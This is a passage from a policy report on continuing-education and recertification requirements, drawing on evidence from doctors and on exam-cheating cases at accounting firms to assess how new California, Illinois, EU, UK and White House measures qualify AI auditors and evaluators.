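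Connecticut, Wyoming, Oregon and Washington, D.C., introduced requirements of 20 to 30 hours a year during this period, and Alabama raised its own from 12 hours to 25. Doctors' scores in these five places then rose by 0.12 standard deviations relative to scores elsewhere, enough to move a doctor from the 50th percentile to the 54th. California and New Hampshire kept the same yearly hours but gave doctors less time to complete them, as Alabama had done before raising its hours. The shorter deadlines had no clear effect on scores.

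This is the strongest evidence that requiring hours has any effect, but it is limited. Only 1,043 doctors, about 5 percent of the sample, practised in the places that introduced or raised a requirement. There were so few of these places that another change in one or two of them at the same time could have influenced the result. Vandergrift, Gray and Weng (2015) presented an earlier version of the analysis at a conference and found that no single state accounted for the result. All three worked for ABIM.

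The estimate is also rather large for what the requirement could plausibly do. If only one doctor in five took courses because of it, those doctors would each have had to improve by about 0.6 standard deviations to raise the overall average by 0.12. That is enough to move a doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 72nd. In trials, spacing out online lessons improved health professionals' knowledge by about half as much. Either the requirement changed the habits of many more than one in five doctors, or the estimate is too high.

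Evidence from Finland suggests that many doctors take courses even without compulsory hours. *Amount of external CME in groups of specialties* reports that in surveys from the early 2000s, doctors who took any outside courses averaged between 7.6 and 8.8 days a year. At six hours a day, 7.6 days is about 46 hours, near the top of the 15 to 50 hours a year that American states required in 2013. The average leaves out doctors who took no courses, whom a requirement would affect most. Finnish law also requires employers to make sure that doctors get enough continuing education, so the system is not purely voluntary.

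Every doctor in Vandergrift and colleagues' study faced an examination as well as the state's requirement. The prospect of failing may have led them to pay more attention in courses, or to choose courses on what the examination covered. If so, the same hours would achieve less without an examination. But the effect could also be larger without one, since doctors who are studying for an examination have less to gain from extra courses. The outcome was a test score, so the study cannot show whether patients got better care.

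### Requiring a particular subject

Required hours on a named subject may be more useful than hours on subjects practitioners choose themselves. In *Association of Selected State Policies and Requirements for Buprenorphine Treatment*, Stein, Saloner and colleagues (2023) studied states that required doctors to take courses on drug misuse and addiction to renew their licences. They used pharmacy records from 2006 to 2018 to count the months of treatment people received with buprenorphine, a drug for opioid addiction.

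In the first year after a state introduced the requirement, its residents received 7 more months of treatment per 1,000 people than the researchers would otherwise have expected. By the fifth year the difference was 11.4 months, although the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 22.3. For comparison, Americans received 10.9 months of treatment per 1,000 people in 2012 and 22.8 in 2018.

An increase of that size is hard to attribute to a few hours of courses. Treatment had begun to rise in the year before the requirement took effect, perhaps because doctors were preparing for it or because these states were already making other efforts against opioid addiction. The researchers allowed for this early rise by measuring change from 13 months before the requirement began. They found no association between treatment and the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance that covers about 40 percent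 of treatment for opioid addiction. That result is surprising enough to suggest some caution about the other estimates.

*High-volume buprenorphine prescribers* (2025) found no significant association between required courses and the number of doctors who treated many patients. Its explanation is that courses may encourage general practitioners to treat a few patients each, but make little difference to specialists who already know the drug. If so, a compulsory subject helps most where many practitioners avoid a task because they feel unprepared.

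Comparable studies of nurses, accountants and engineers seem to be very scarce. One reason may be that insurers and hospitals record what happens to each doctor's patients, while an engineer's mistake might not come to light for decades and accountants audit in teams. Almost every American jurisdiction had a requirement for accountants by 2010, so few accountants without one remain for comparison. Engineers would be easier to compare, since several states still require no hours. Until someone makes that comparison, the case for hour requirements in these professions rests mostly on evidence from medicine and on common sense.

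### Doctors who left when revalidation began

Britain introduced revalidation for doctors in December 2012, partly to detect those providing unsafe care. *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice* (Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues, 2019) followed 19,334 consultants (senior hospital doctors) in England from 2009 to 2015. The study used hospital records to see who stopped treating patients in the National Health Service (NHS), and adjusted for age, sex, specialty and workload.

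Consultants waiting for their first revalidation decision left at 2.33 times the rate of consultants before the policy. At the same time, the government was reorganising the NHS and had cut the limit on tax-favoured pension savings, which gave well-paid older doctors another reason to retire. Consultants who had already passed revalidation also left at a higher rate than before the policy, by a factor of 1.85.

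The researchers suggest that if those other changes explain all of the increase among consultants who had passed, the gap between the two figures is the effect of revalidation. On that assumption, waiting for revalidation raised the risk of leaving by about 26 percent (2.33 ÷ 1.85 = 1.26), far less than a doubling. Even this may be too high. A consultant who planned to retire in 2015 had little reason to go through revalidation in 2014, so some may have left only a few months earlier than planned.

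Counts of licences exaggerate the loss much more. British doctors gave up 7,994 licences in the three years before revalidation and 33,148 in the three and a half years after it began, but many of these doctors had already stopped treating patients while keeping their licences.

Surveys of intentions can also mislead. *The general practitioner workforce crisis in England* (Dale, Potter and colleagues, 2016) analysed comments from 42 family doctors who had brought up appraisal or revalidation in a survey of 1,192. Of these, 63 percent rated revalidation as very important to their intention to leave within five years, compared with 15 percent of doctors who had not mentioned it. The 42 were older than the rest and more likely to be near retirement, and the survey did not track who left.

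Gutacker and colleagues tested whether revalidation had mainly driven out the worst doctors, which would have made some departures welcome. They compared deaths within 30 days of admission among patients of consultants who left and consultants who stayed, before and after the policy. After the policy, consultants who left had slightly worse results in one of four comparisons, planned surgery, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for making four comparisons. Death rates are a crude measure of a doctor's work, so they may have missed some poor performers who left. Still, there is no good evidence that revalidation mainly put off the doctors it was meant to catch, and losing competent people to paperwork would do more harm in a small occupation such as AI evaluation.

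The study does not show whether revalidation improved the work of consultants who stayed. The policy applied to every practising doctor in the country, which left no similar group for comparison. Doctors had different revalidation dates, but these were not assigned at random. A body that certifies AI evaluators could avoid this problem by assigning the first renewal dates at random and comparing the early groups with those still waiting.

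## What practitioners report and what cheating cases reveal

Doctors who have to recertify can describe how burdensome the process is and whether it seems relevant to their work, which hospital records cannot show. Disciplinary cases against accountants show how people earn credit for courses without learning from them.

### What doctors and nurses say about recertification

American specialty boards long called their recertification programmes "maintenance of certification". In *Physician Attitudes About Maintenance of Certification*, Cook, Blachman and colleagues (2016) asked a random sample of 4,583 doctors from all specialties about these programmes. Only 988 (22 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 24 percent agreed that the activities were relevant to their patients, 15 percent thought them worth the time and effort, and 81 percent called them a burden.

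The National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, a rival certifying body, points out that the 15 percent falls to 4 percent without the doctors who agreed only slightly. The survey can't support the board's claim that nearly all doctors consider recertification unhelpful, because almost four-fifths of the invited doctors did not reply, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to respond.

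A much larger survey had similar results. The Texas Medical Association's *Can 34,616 Physicians Be Wrong About MOC?* reports that 12 percent of the doctors who answered valued the programme, 41 percent did not, and 46 percent had mixed feelings. Fifty-eight percent said it cost too much, and 48 percent said it did not accurately measure their ability as clinicians. Despite its size, this survey is weaker evidence than the smaller one. An article on the doctors' network Doximity notes that the respondents were only 4.5 percent of American doctors and that the results were not adjusted for who chose to answer. Still, the two surveys agree closely enough to suggest that dissatisfaction is common.

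Many of the doctors with mixed feelings may find the activities useful but too time-consuming. *Primary care physicians’ perceptions of practice improvement as a professional responsibility* (2018) reports 627 doctors' views on the quality-improvement projects that recertification involved. Fifty-five percent agreed that a project could improve care, but 75 percent said that it took too much time, and 44 percent said that it duplicated improvement work they were already doing.

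Doctors also seem reluctant to let the boards examine their work directly. The Ohio Academy of Family Physicians reports that, in the survey of 34,616 doctors, only 24 percent chose an assessment of the quality and safety of their care from a list of options, while 34 percent chose an open-book exam. Some wanted the programme to focus on courses relevant to their practice.

In 2015, about 26,000 doctors in Britain, roughly one in six of those invited, answered a survey for an evaluation of revalidation commissioned by the General Medical Council. About two in five said their latest appraisal had led them to change their practice, behaviour or learning. Nurses seem to have found revalidation manageable. The research company Ipsos MORI, which evaluated the process for the Nursing and Midwifery Council, reported that nurses particularly valued the written reflections and the discussion with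 a colleague.

None of these surveys shows whether the checks keep anyone competent. Doctors are poor judges of their own weaknesses, so a doctor who says recertification taught them nothing could be wrong, and so could one who says an appraisal improved their practice. Their reports of how long the paperwork took are much more reliable.

### The protest against the specialty boards

The complaints became an organised protest in 2014. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) had begun to require recertification activities every few years, in addition to an examination every ten years, and to report publicly whether doctors were taking part. More and more hospitals were also making certification a condition of working there. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* reports that nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition to revoke ABIM's changes.

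Doctors' complaints were partly about fees. The participation fee for general internal medicine rose from $795 in 2000 to $1,940 in 2014. The article gives the increase as 244 percent, but it is 144 percent. The total cost was far higher than the fee, at an estimated $23,607 per general internist over ten years, most of it the value of the doctor's own time. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from $5,380 to $66,383.

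The cost averages about $2,400 a year, far less than the estimated saving to Medicare for each doctor who had to recertify. But Medicare would receive the saving while doctors bore the cost, so doctors had reason to object even if the programme worked.

ABIM apologised in February 2015 and suspended some of the new requirements. Opponents of the programme had just founded the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, which offered doctors a certificate they could renew with continuing-education hours and no further examination. Doctors unhappy with ABIM's certificate could therefore look for an easier one, though it was useful only where hospitals and insurers accepted it.

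In early 2018 the boards set up an independent commission of 27 people, including practising doctors and health care executives (ABMS, 2019). Among other things, the commission recommended renaming the programme, which it hoped would win back disaffected doctors (The Hospitalist, 2019). The boards now call it "continuing certification". ABMS (2019) responded that many of the recommendations supported changes the boards had already begun, especially new forms of assessment meant to help doctors learn. ABIM's quarterly questions are one result.

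The boards defend the newer assessments with their own surveys. ABMS's *Board Certified Physicians Say Assessments Support Learning* reports that 97.1 percent of allergists surveyed between 2019 and 2022 found the questions relevant to their practice, and 92.9 percent said the exercise helped identify gaps. These doctors had just completed a set of questions and were rating the content, so their answers don't contradict complaints about cost. But they suggest that doctors object less to tests when the questions resemble their work.

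The public seems to want more checking than doctors do. In a 2025 ABMS-sponsored survey of more than 1,500 American adults, 90 percent said periodic evaluations of doctors' knowledge should go beyond continuing-education credits. Patients do not sit the tests or directly pay the fees, so agreeing places little burden on them. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (Peri and Eisenberg, 2025) reports that doctors still find the programme time-consuming and expensive, and that many question it because there is no firm evidence of its benefits.

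### How accountants passed tests without learning

An online course for accountants normally ends in a test, which should at least show that the accountant paid attention. Large accounting firms teach and test their own staff in many of these courses, and they lose working time while the staff study. Since 2019, regulators have found widespread cheating on such tests.

| Firm | Who cheated | Period | How it came to light | Main penalty |
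| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KPMG, United States | Auditors at all levels, including lead partners | Until at least 2018 | KPMG's leadership learned of it and told the regulator | $50 million in 2019, which also covered use of stolen inspection plans |
| EY, United States | Over 200 auditors, then hundreds more | 2012–2015 and 2017–2021 | Reports by employees | $100 million in 2022 |
| KPMG, Australia | More than 1,100 partners and staff | 2016–2020 | The firm investigated and reported itself | $450,000 in 2021 |
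| KPMG, Netherlands | Hundreds, including the head of its audit practice | 2017–2022 | Whistleblowers, during a regulator's investigation | $25 million in 2024 |
| Deloitte, PwC and EY, Netherlands | Hundreds at each firm, including partners | 2018–2022 | Investigations by American and Dutch regulators | $3 million, $3 million and $2.5 million in 2025 |
| Forvis Mazars, Netherlands | About 80 | 2018–2023 | An investigation that the Dutch regulator requested | €446,000 in 2025 |
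| BDO, Netherlands | Several hundred, including partners | 2018–2023 | The firm's own investigation | €765,000 in 2025 |

At KPMG in the United States, people who had passed a test emailed pictures of their answers to colleagues. Some also found that they could lower a test's pass mark by editing its web link. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found that some auditors had passed with less than 25 percent of their answers correct. A flaw in EY's software let people pass with as few as one correct answer, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022).

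After EY dealt with that flaw, its staff shared answer keys instead. Between 2017 and 2021, 49 of them sent or received keys to the ethics exams that accountants in most states must pass to get a licence. Hundreds of others cheated on continuing-education courses, some of which also covered ethics.

Many of those who cheated at EY told the firm's investigators that they had done so because of work commitments, or because they had failed a test several times. The people who could not pass presumably needed the course most, but using answer keys concealed that need. KPMG staff had a further reason to cheat, because an auditor who failed three times could not do audit work until they passed, and staff expected failure to affect their pay.

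Warnings had little effect. In June 2019, after the SEC fined KPMG, the head of EY's American firm told all staff that sharing answers was highly unethical. Even so, 91 auditors later requested, used or shared answer keys. EY kept issuing warnings but added no new controls to detect cheating. At KPMG in the Netherlands, the overwhelming majority of those involved cheated at least once after the SEC's fine became public.

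Senior staff were often involved. According to the PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024), the head of the Dutch firm's audit practice had subordinates sit with him while he took online tests. The chairman of the board that supervised the firm's management left for a meeting during one of his tests, and a staff member finished the test for him. Junior employees in that position would find it hard to refuse or complain.

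Few people reported their colleagues. Nobody had used KPMG's American ethics hotline to report answer sharing before the firm investigated. BDO in the Netherlands received no internal reports, which the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM, 2025) gives as one sign that the firm failed to detect the fraud. Forvis Mazars' *Investigation into irregularities in examinations completed* (2025) reports that about 20 employees knew about answer sharing and said nothing. At EY, some employees kept quiet to avoid getting colleagues into trouble, and others said they had not realised that sharing answers was cheating. These cases are a reason for caution about systems in which a colleague confirms a practitioner's records.

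A random audit of certificates would not have caught these accountants, because their certificates were genuine. KPMG's Dutch firm made the same mistake internally by monitoring only whether people had completed their courses and tests, so it could not distinguish those who had copied every answer from those who had studied.

The largest fines punished dishonesty towards regulators as well as cheating. On the day the SEC asked EY about complaints of cheating, an employee reported receiving answers to an ethics examination. EY's reply the next day implied that it had no current problem, and the firm never corrected that impression. The SEC learned the truth almost nine months later from the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms. It fined EY $100 million and required the firm to hire two outside consultants (SEC, *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating*, 2022). The California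 Board of Accountancy (2023) later added two years' probation and a $1.8 million penalty.

KPMG's Dutch firm also gave false information to investigators, and the PCAOB (2024) fined it $25 million, a record for that regulator. It also fined the head of the audit practice $150,000 and permanently barred him from working for the firms it oversees. The other three large Dutch firms each paid about a tenth as much as KPMG's firm. The PCAOB (2025) said their fines would have been significantly larger if they had not cooperated.

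### Inspections can be gamed too

The KPMG case in the United States also involved inspections of the firm's audits, which are much harder to fake than a course test. A PCAOB employee passed lists of planned inspections to former colleagues who had joined KPMG. In 2016 the firm used a list to review the files of seven bank audits before the deadline for locking them, and some audit teams revised their files.

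That year, inspectors did not criticize how KPMG had audited the banks' general reserves for bad loans, an area where it had often done badly. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits and found deficiencies in how loan-loss reserves had been audited in six of them. Inspections therefore depend on keeping secret which audits will be inspected. That would be difficult in AI evaluation, where inspectors and the people they inspect would often be former colleagues.

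### What the Dutch profession changed

The AFM's *Deloitte, PwC and EY fined for exam fraud, now under intensive supervision* (2025) attributes the fraud to time pressure, commercial interests, a lack of direction and the bad example set by senior staff. Schweppe (2026) observes in *Lessen uit een ongemakkelijk dossier* (Lessons from an uncomfortable file) that continuing education is compulsory but brings in no revenue, and in the busy season some accountants treated the tests as an obstacle.

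The NBA, the Dutch professional body for accountants, asked the firms for the names of those involved so that it could bring disciplinary cases where necessary. The firms did not provide them and said their own sanctions were enough. An individual accountant could therefore cheat on a compulsory test without the NBA finding out.

The NBA also required every accountant to take an online knowledge test every two years. It suspended the test in late 2023 after finding that people were sharing those answers too, and later abolished it as a general requirement. According to Accountant's *Meer houvast minder verplichtingen* (2026), the NBA will now test people in person and only in certain situations, for example when the AFM has concerns about accounting firms. Testing in person makes the remaining tests more trustworthy, but most accountants will no longer take one. The FD, a Dutch financial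 newspaper, warned that reflecting on one's own learning is no substitute for a test.

These cases don't show how common cheating is, because regulators investigated firms they had some reason to suspect. Large firms also keep emails that investigators can search, whereas an accountant working alone leaves little trace. The problem clearly extends beyond one firm or country, since the PCAOB had sanctioned nine firms for answer sharing by April 2024 and three more by June 2025. The cases also don't show that people who cheated did worse audits, because regulators didn't compare their work with that of colleagues who passed honestly.

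### Using AI to pass training tests

AI makes this kind of cheating easier to do alone. In July 2025, a partner at KPMG Australia uploaded material from a compulsory course on AI use to an AI tool to help answer a test question. The firm's monitoring software detected this in August, according to Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026). The partner, a registered company auditor, had to retake the test and lost about A$10,000 in income.

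KPMG Australia found 28 cases of staff using AI in internal tests between July and February. The figure partly reflects how hard the firm was looking, since it had introduced new monitoring tools in 2024, according to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. The firm also had a particular reason to look, because the PCAOB had fined it over the earlier answer sharing, as Ho (2021) describes in *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*. Other firms with no reported cases may not be checking.

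Australia's corporate regulator said audit firms did not have to report this kind of misconduct, because individual partners are supposed to report themselves to their professional body. The regulator would take no further action unless that body began disciplinary proceedings, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). KPMG plans to publish the number of cases in its annual results.

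When employees share test answers, a colleague may keep the email or report the cheating. Reports from employees exposed much of the cheating at EY and at KPMG in the Netherlands. Asking an AI model for the answers avoids this risk because no colleague is involved. A firm can monitor its own computers, but it is unlikely to notice an employee photographing the questions with a personal phone.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global professional body based in Britain, has responded by moving its exams back to supervised centres. Its chief executive said that safeguards for remote exams could not keep up with cheating methods, particularly those that use AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. Since March 2026, students have had to take scheduled exams at a centre unless their country has none, according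 to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. In November 2025, ACCA stopped selling remote places for exams that students can book at any time, with the same exception, but it still honours places already bought. A diploma in sustainability remains available remotely everywhere.

ACCA's change applies to students trying to qualify, not to members completing their yearly continuing education. Accountants may therefore be supervised more strictly when they enter the profession than at any time afterwards, even though the same AI tools can answer both kinds of test.

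ABIM's quarterly questions have a similar weakness because doctors answer them at home, although they can still help doctors who try to answer before looking anything up. The problem is harder to avoid for AI evaluators, who use AI models in their work, so a test that banned the models would be unrealistic. A certifying body could let evaluators use a model to investigate a flawed test, then question them in person about why they accepted or rejected the model's conclusions.

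## What laws now ask of AI auditors

California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and six leading AI companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. Britain is preparing to certify auditors, and the European Union has rules for organisations that assess high-risk AI systems. None of these measures requires a set number of hours of continuing education. Most require competence of a firm or team, so an individual auditor could work for years without having to show that their knowledge is current.

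California will control who may sell certain audits, but its new laws do not require any developer to buy one. Illinois will require the largest developers to buy an audit every year from an auditor they choose.

### California's register of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, as Fox-Sowell reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One, AB 1405, sets up a public register run by the state's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

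Registration is therefore a kind of licence, since the work is illegal without it. But applicants do not have to pass an examination or hold any qualification. They give their contact details, the California laws under which they audit, a description of their services in up to 500 words, and the procedure they follow, including any standards they apply. They must also list any relevant certifications or accreditations they hold.

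The register probably excludes much model testing, so people who test models are less likely to need registration than people who audit companies' practices. For example, an evaluator who checks whether a model could help someone build a weapon is not auditing a control required by state law, unless the developer relies on that test to meet its legal duties.

A registered auditor must ensure that the people assigned to an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do it competently. Judging the team as a whole is sensible, because few people understand both governance records and the weaknesses of AI models. But one up-to-date specialist could satisfy the requirement for a team of ten, and the firm decides whether its own team meets the standard.

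The firm pays an annual fee but does not have to prove its competence again. Auditors have 90 days to report any change that makes their published information materially inaccurate or incomplete. A firm would presumably have to report that a certificate it had listed had expired, but it would have nothing to report if its specialist had stopped keeping up with the field.

The agency can investigate an auditor after a report of a violation. It can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general, but it must first give written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law does not provide for random checks or routine inspections of completed audits, so enforcement depends on complaints, and developers have little reason to complain about a lenient auditor.

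Employees of the audit firm are a more promising source of complaints, as in the EY cheating case. The law forbids firms from retaliating against employees who have reasonable cause to report a violation. Auditors must also keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years, so an investigator could examine them.

### The exception for accountants

Accountants licensed in California must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its standards on competence and independence if they follow their own profession's rules. These include the state's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards, which cover an accountant's reports on whether someone else's claims are sound. The exception also covers accounting firms and their employees.

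The AICPA's code requires professional competence, so an accountant who knew nothing about AI could not properly take on an AI audit alone. But accountants in California complete 80 hours of continuing education every two years, and none of it has to be about AI.

The exception may also limit what the agency can do later. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow any additional competence standards the agency adopts, but the exception treats accountants as having met this duty, among others. If the agency required 20 hours of AI education a year, then on a plain reading a research organisation would have to comply, while an accounting firm bidding for the same audit would not. The agency could try to close this gap with its general power to make regulations, but accountants could argue that the legislature had already exempted them.

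Complaints about accountants are also handled differently. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The board has long experience disciplining accountants and can revoke their licences, but its investigators would need to be able to recognise a poor AI audit.

Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and can be attacked, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. She thinks neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. If she is right, meeting accountancy rules is by itself weak evidence that someone can audit AI, and so is a background in testing models.

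### Designating verification organisations

The other Californian law, SB 813, requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending or ending a designation by 1 January 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

An organisation applying to become an IVO must submit qualifications that demonstrate its competence, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to check the application. This test is much stricter than the register's because someone outside the organisation reviews the evidence first.

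The agency must consider, among other things, whether the organisation employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise". The law does not define "sufficient", so the agency will have to. It could ask for years of experience, examples of past evaluations or a current personal certificate.

An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods and describes any changes to its governance, funding or application. Since the application includes the organisation's qualifications, an IVO that lost its main experts would probably have to disclose this, though perhaps many months after they left. The law sets no expiry date for designations.

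The suspension procedures must consider misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the organisation's competence. A badly mistaken audit could lead to suspension if it became public. But evaluators' knowledge can go out of date without causing an obvious mistake, and someone reading a yearly summary of their methods would notice only if they knew the methods were obsolete.

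SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology changes, but it does not specify whether existing IVOs must reapply when the criteria change. If they are not required to, the oldest organisations could be held to the most outdated criteria, much as internists certified before 1990 were exempt from re-examination.

Developers don't have to use an IVO. One reason to use one is that, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Auditors can also stay in business without becoming IVOs. This limits how demanding the agency can be, because auditors may not apply if designation costs more than it brings in.

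The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, but their employers would benefit from lenient rules for the people who assess them.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Laws in California and New York rely mainly on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

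The audits begin on 1 January 2028. They apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties to publish and follow a safety framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in the safety of frontier models. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

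Read literally, the second phrase covers a firm that once employed a safety expert, even if the expert has since left, and it does not require the expert to work on the audit. A court might well expect more, since the firm must also be competent to perform the audit in question. But the law could still allow a firm to win work on the reputation of people who have left.

The developer decides whether an auditor is competent enough to hire. No state body approves auditors, keeps a register of them or has a specific power to bar one. The penalties apply to developers. A developer that fails to have a proper audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that hired an obviously unqualified firm might be fined, but only if the attorney general sued, and the auditor could keep working for other developers.

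Illinois makes individual auditors easier to identify than California does. The audit report must list everyone who worked on it, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer publishes a copy, with redactions, and sends one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Unless the names are redacted, outsiders could check whether the lead auditor holds a current certificate.

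Checking the quality of the work would be harder. To protect its secrets, a developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and stop them from copying or removing anything, so anyone who reviewed the audit later, as peer reviewers do in accountancy, might have few files to read.

The Illinois audits begin on California's deadline for publishing its IVO criteria. An Illinois developer could then hire a California-designated IVO and cite the designation as evidence of competence. If enough developers did so, California's criteria would in practice become a qualification in Illinois too.

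### The White House accord and a draft federal law

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed an accord with President Trump. It calls for each company to have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

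According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place. Some auditors could therefore start work before their clients have set the standards for the controls being audited. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

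Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they could add qualifications for auditors, but they would then be setting requirements for the people who assess them.

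Congress has not passed a comparable requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. A federal law could also affect Illinois, which lets developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the state designates the federal law's audit and reporting requirements as equivalent or stricter.

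### Assessment bodies in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on "notified bodies", organisations that a member state designates to check products before they go on sale. They assess only some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside assessment, like medical devices. Developers of most other high-risk systems assess those systems themselves.

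Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to have enough staff permanently available with experience and knowledge of the relevant kinds of AI, of data and of the Act's requirements. The body must also take part in European standard-setting or stay up to date with the relevant standards. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring continuing education, but it applies to the organisation and does not set training hours for its staff.

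National authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation if the body no longer meets the requirements, and the European Commission can investigate doubts about its competence. An authority that interpreted "up to date" strictly could ask for each assessor's training records.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate these models, who must have relevant scientific or technical expertise. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also asks developers of the most advanced models to use qualified external evaluators, who should know the risk in question and have experience testing models. Developers are exempt if they search early enough and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, which suggests that the code's drafters expected a shortage.

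### Britain's plan to certify individuals first

Britain has no law on who may audit AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, a broad term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. The government could support certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms, and it chose to start with individuals.

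The main reason was that technical standards for AI are still developing. Certifying a process, such as a test for bias, could imply that experts agree on how to do it when they do not. It could also make firms slow to change their methods as practice improves. In cybersecurity, certifying a product under one international scheme takes six months to a year on average. Accrediting firms has a similar problem, because accreditors have few standards to apply.

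People can adapt more easily than a certified process, but only if they keep learning. The roadmap mentions the need for professional development but sets no hours or renewal period. It also found that existing certificates were of uncertain quality and that no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service had issued one.

Firms mostly train AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and few are useful in practice, according to research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute. This suggests a practical difficulty with requiring training hours now. A regulator that accepted only outside courses would push auditors towards poor ones. If it also accepted in-house training, it would be relying on firms to teach and test their own staff, as the large accounting firms did when their staff shared test answers.

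Britain may have enough people to support a certificate. The roadmap estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance across more than 524 companies. This group is much wider than the few who test the most advanced models, and third-party assurance firms are a relatively small part of it. The government suggested starting with AI auditing because it is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

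The roadmap promised a consortium to prepare for certification, and the consortium launched nine months later, in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads its industry group. Its first-year tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different assurance jobs require, and work out what information assurance firms need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

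A certification scheme is to follow, so it is unlikely to open before the second half of 2027. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the code and the skills framework among the consortium's tasks. The framework matters more for recertification, because nobody can check whether auditors have kept their skills until someone has described those skills.

### Whether California acted too soon

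The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405 at a hearing in 2025. Its representative called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". According to a California Assembly analysis, the Business Software Alliance also noted that auditing was still developing and that audits were costly.

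The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which he said businesses would not work without. He thought registered outside auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI, and called the bill "a good first step".

The comparison with accountancy partly supports the Chamber. People trust financial audits because auditors pass examinations and apply detailed standards that inspectors can check them against. Davis and colleagues' review found much less of this in AI auditing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The UK government likewise thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body.

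However, the hearing was about an earlier draft. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and passed a year later with several changes. According to the California Senate's analysis, the draft would have opened the register by 1 January 2027. The enacted law allows two more years. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist. The agency can also adopt standards of competence but does not have to. Doing so would answer part of the Chamber's objection.

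An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits, according to the California Assembly. The legislature dropped that proposal, which might have helped, and the Government Operations Agency now has to identify suitable standards along with its other work.

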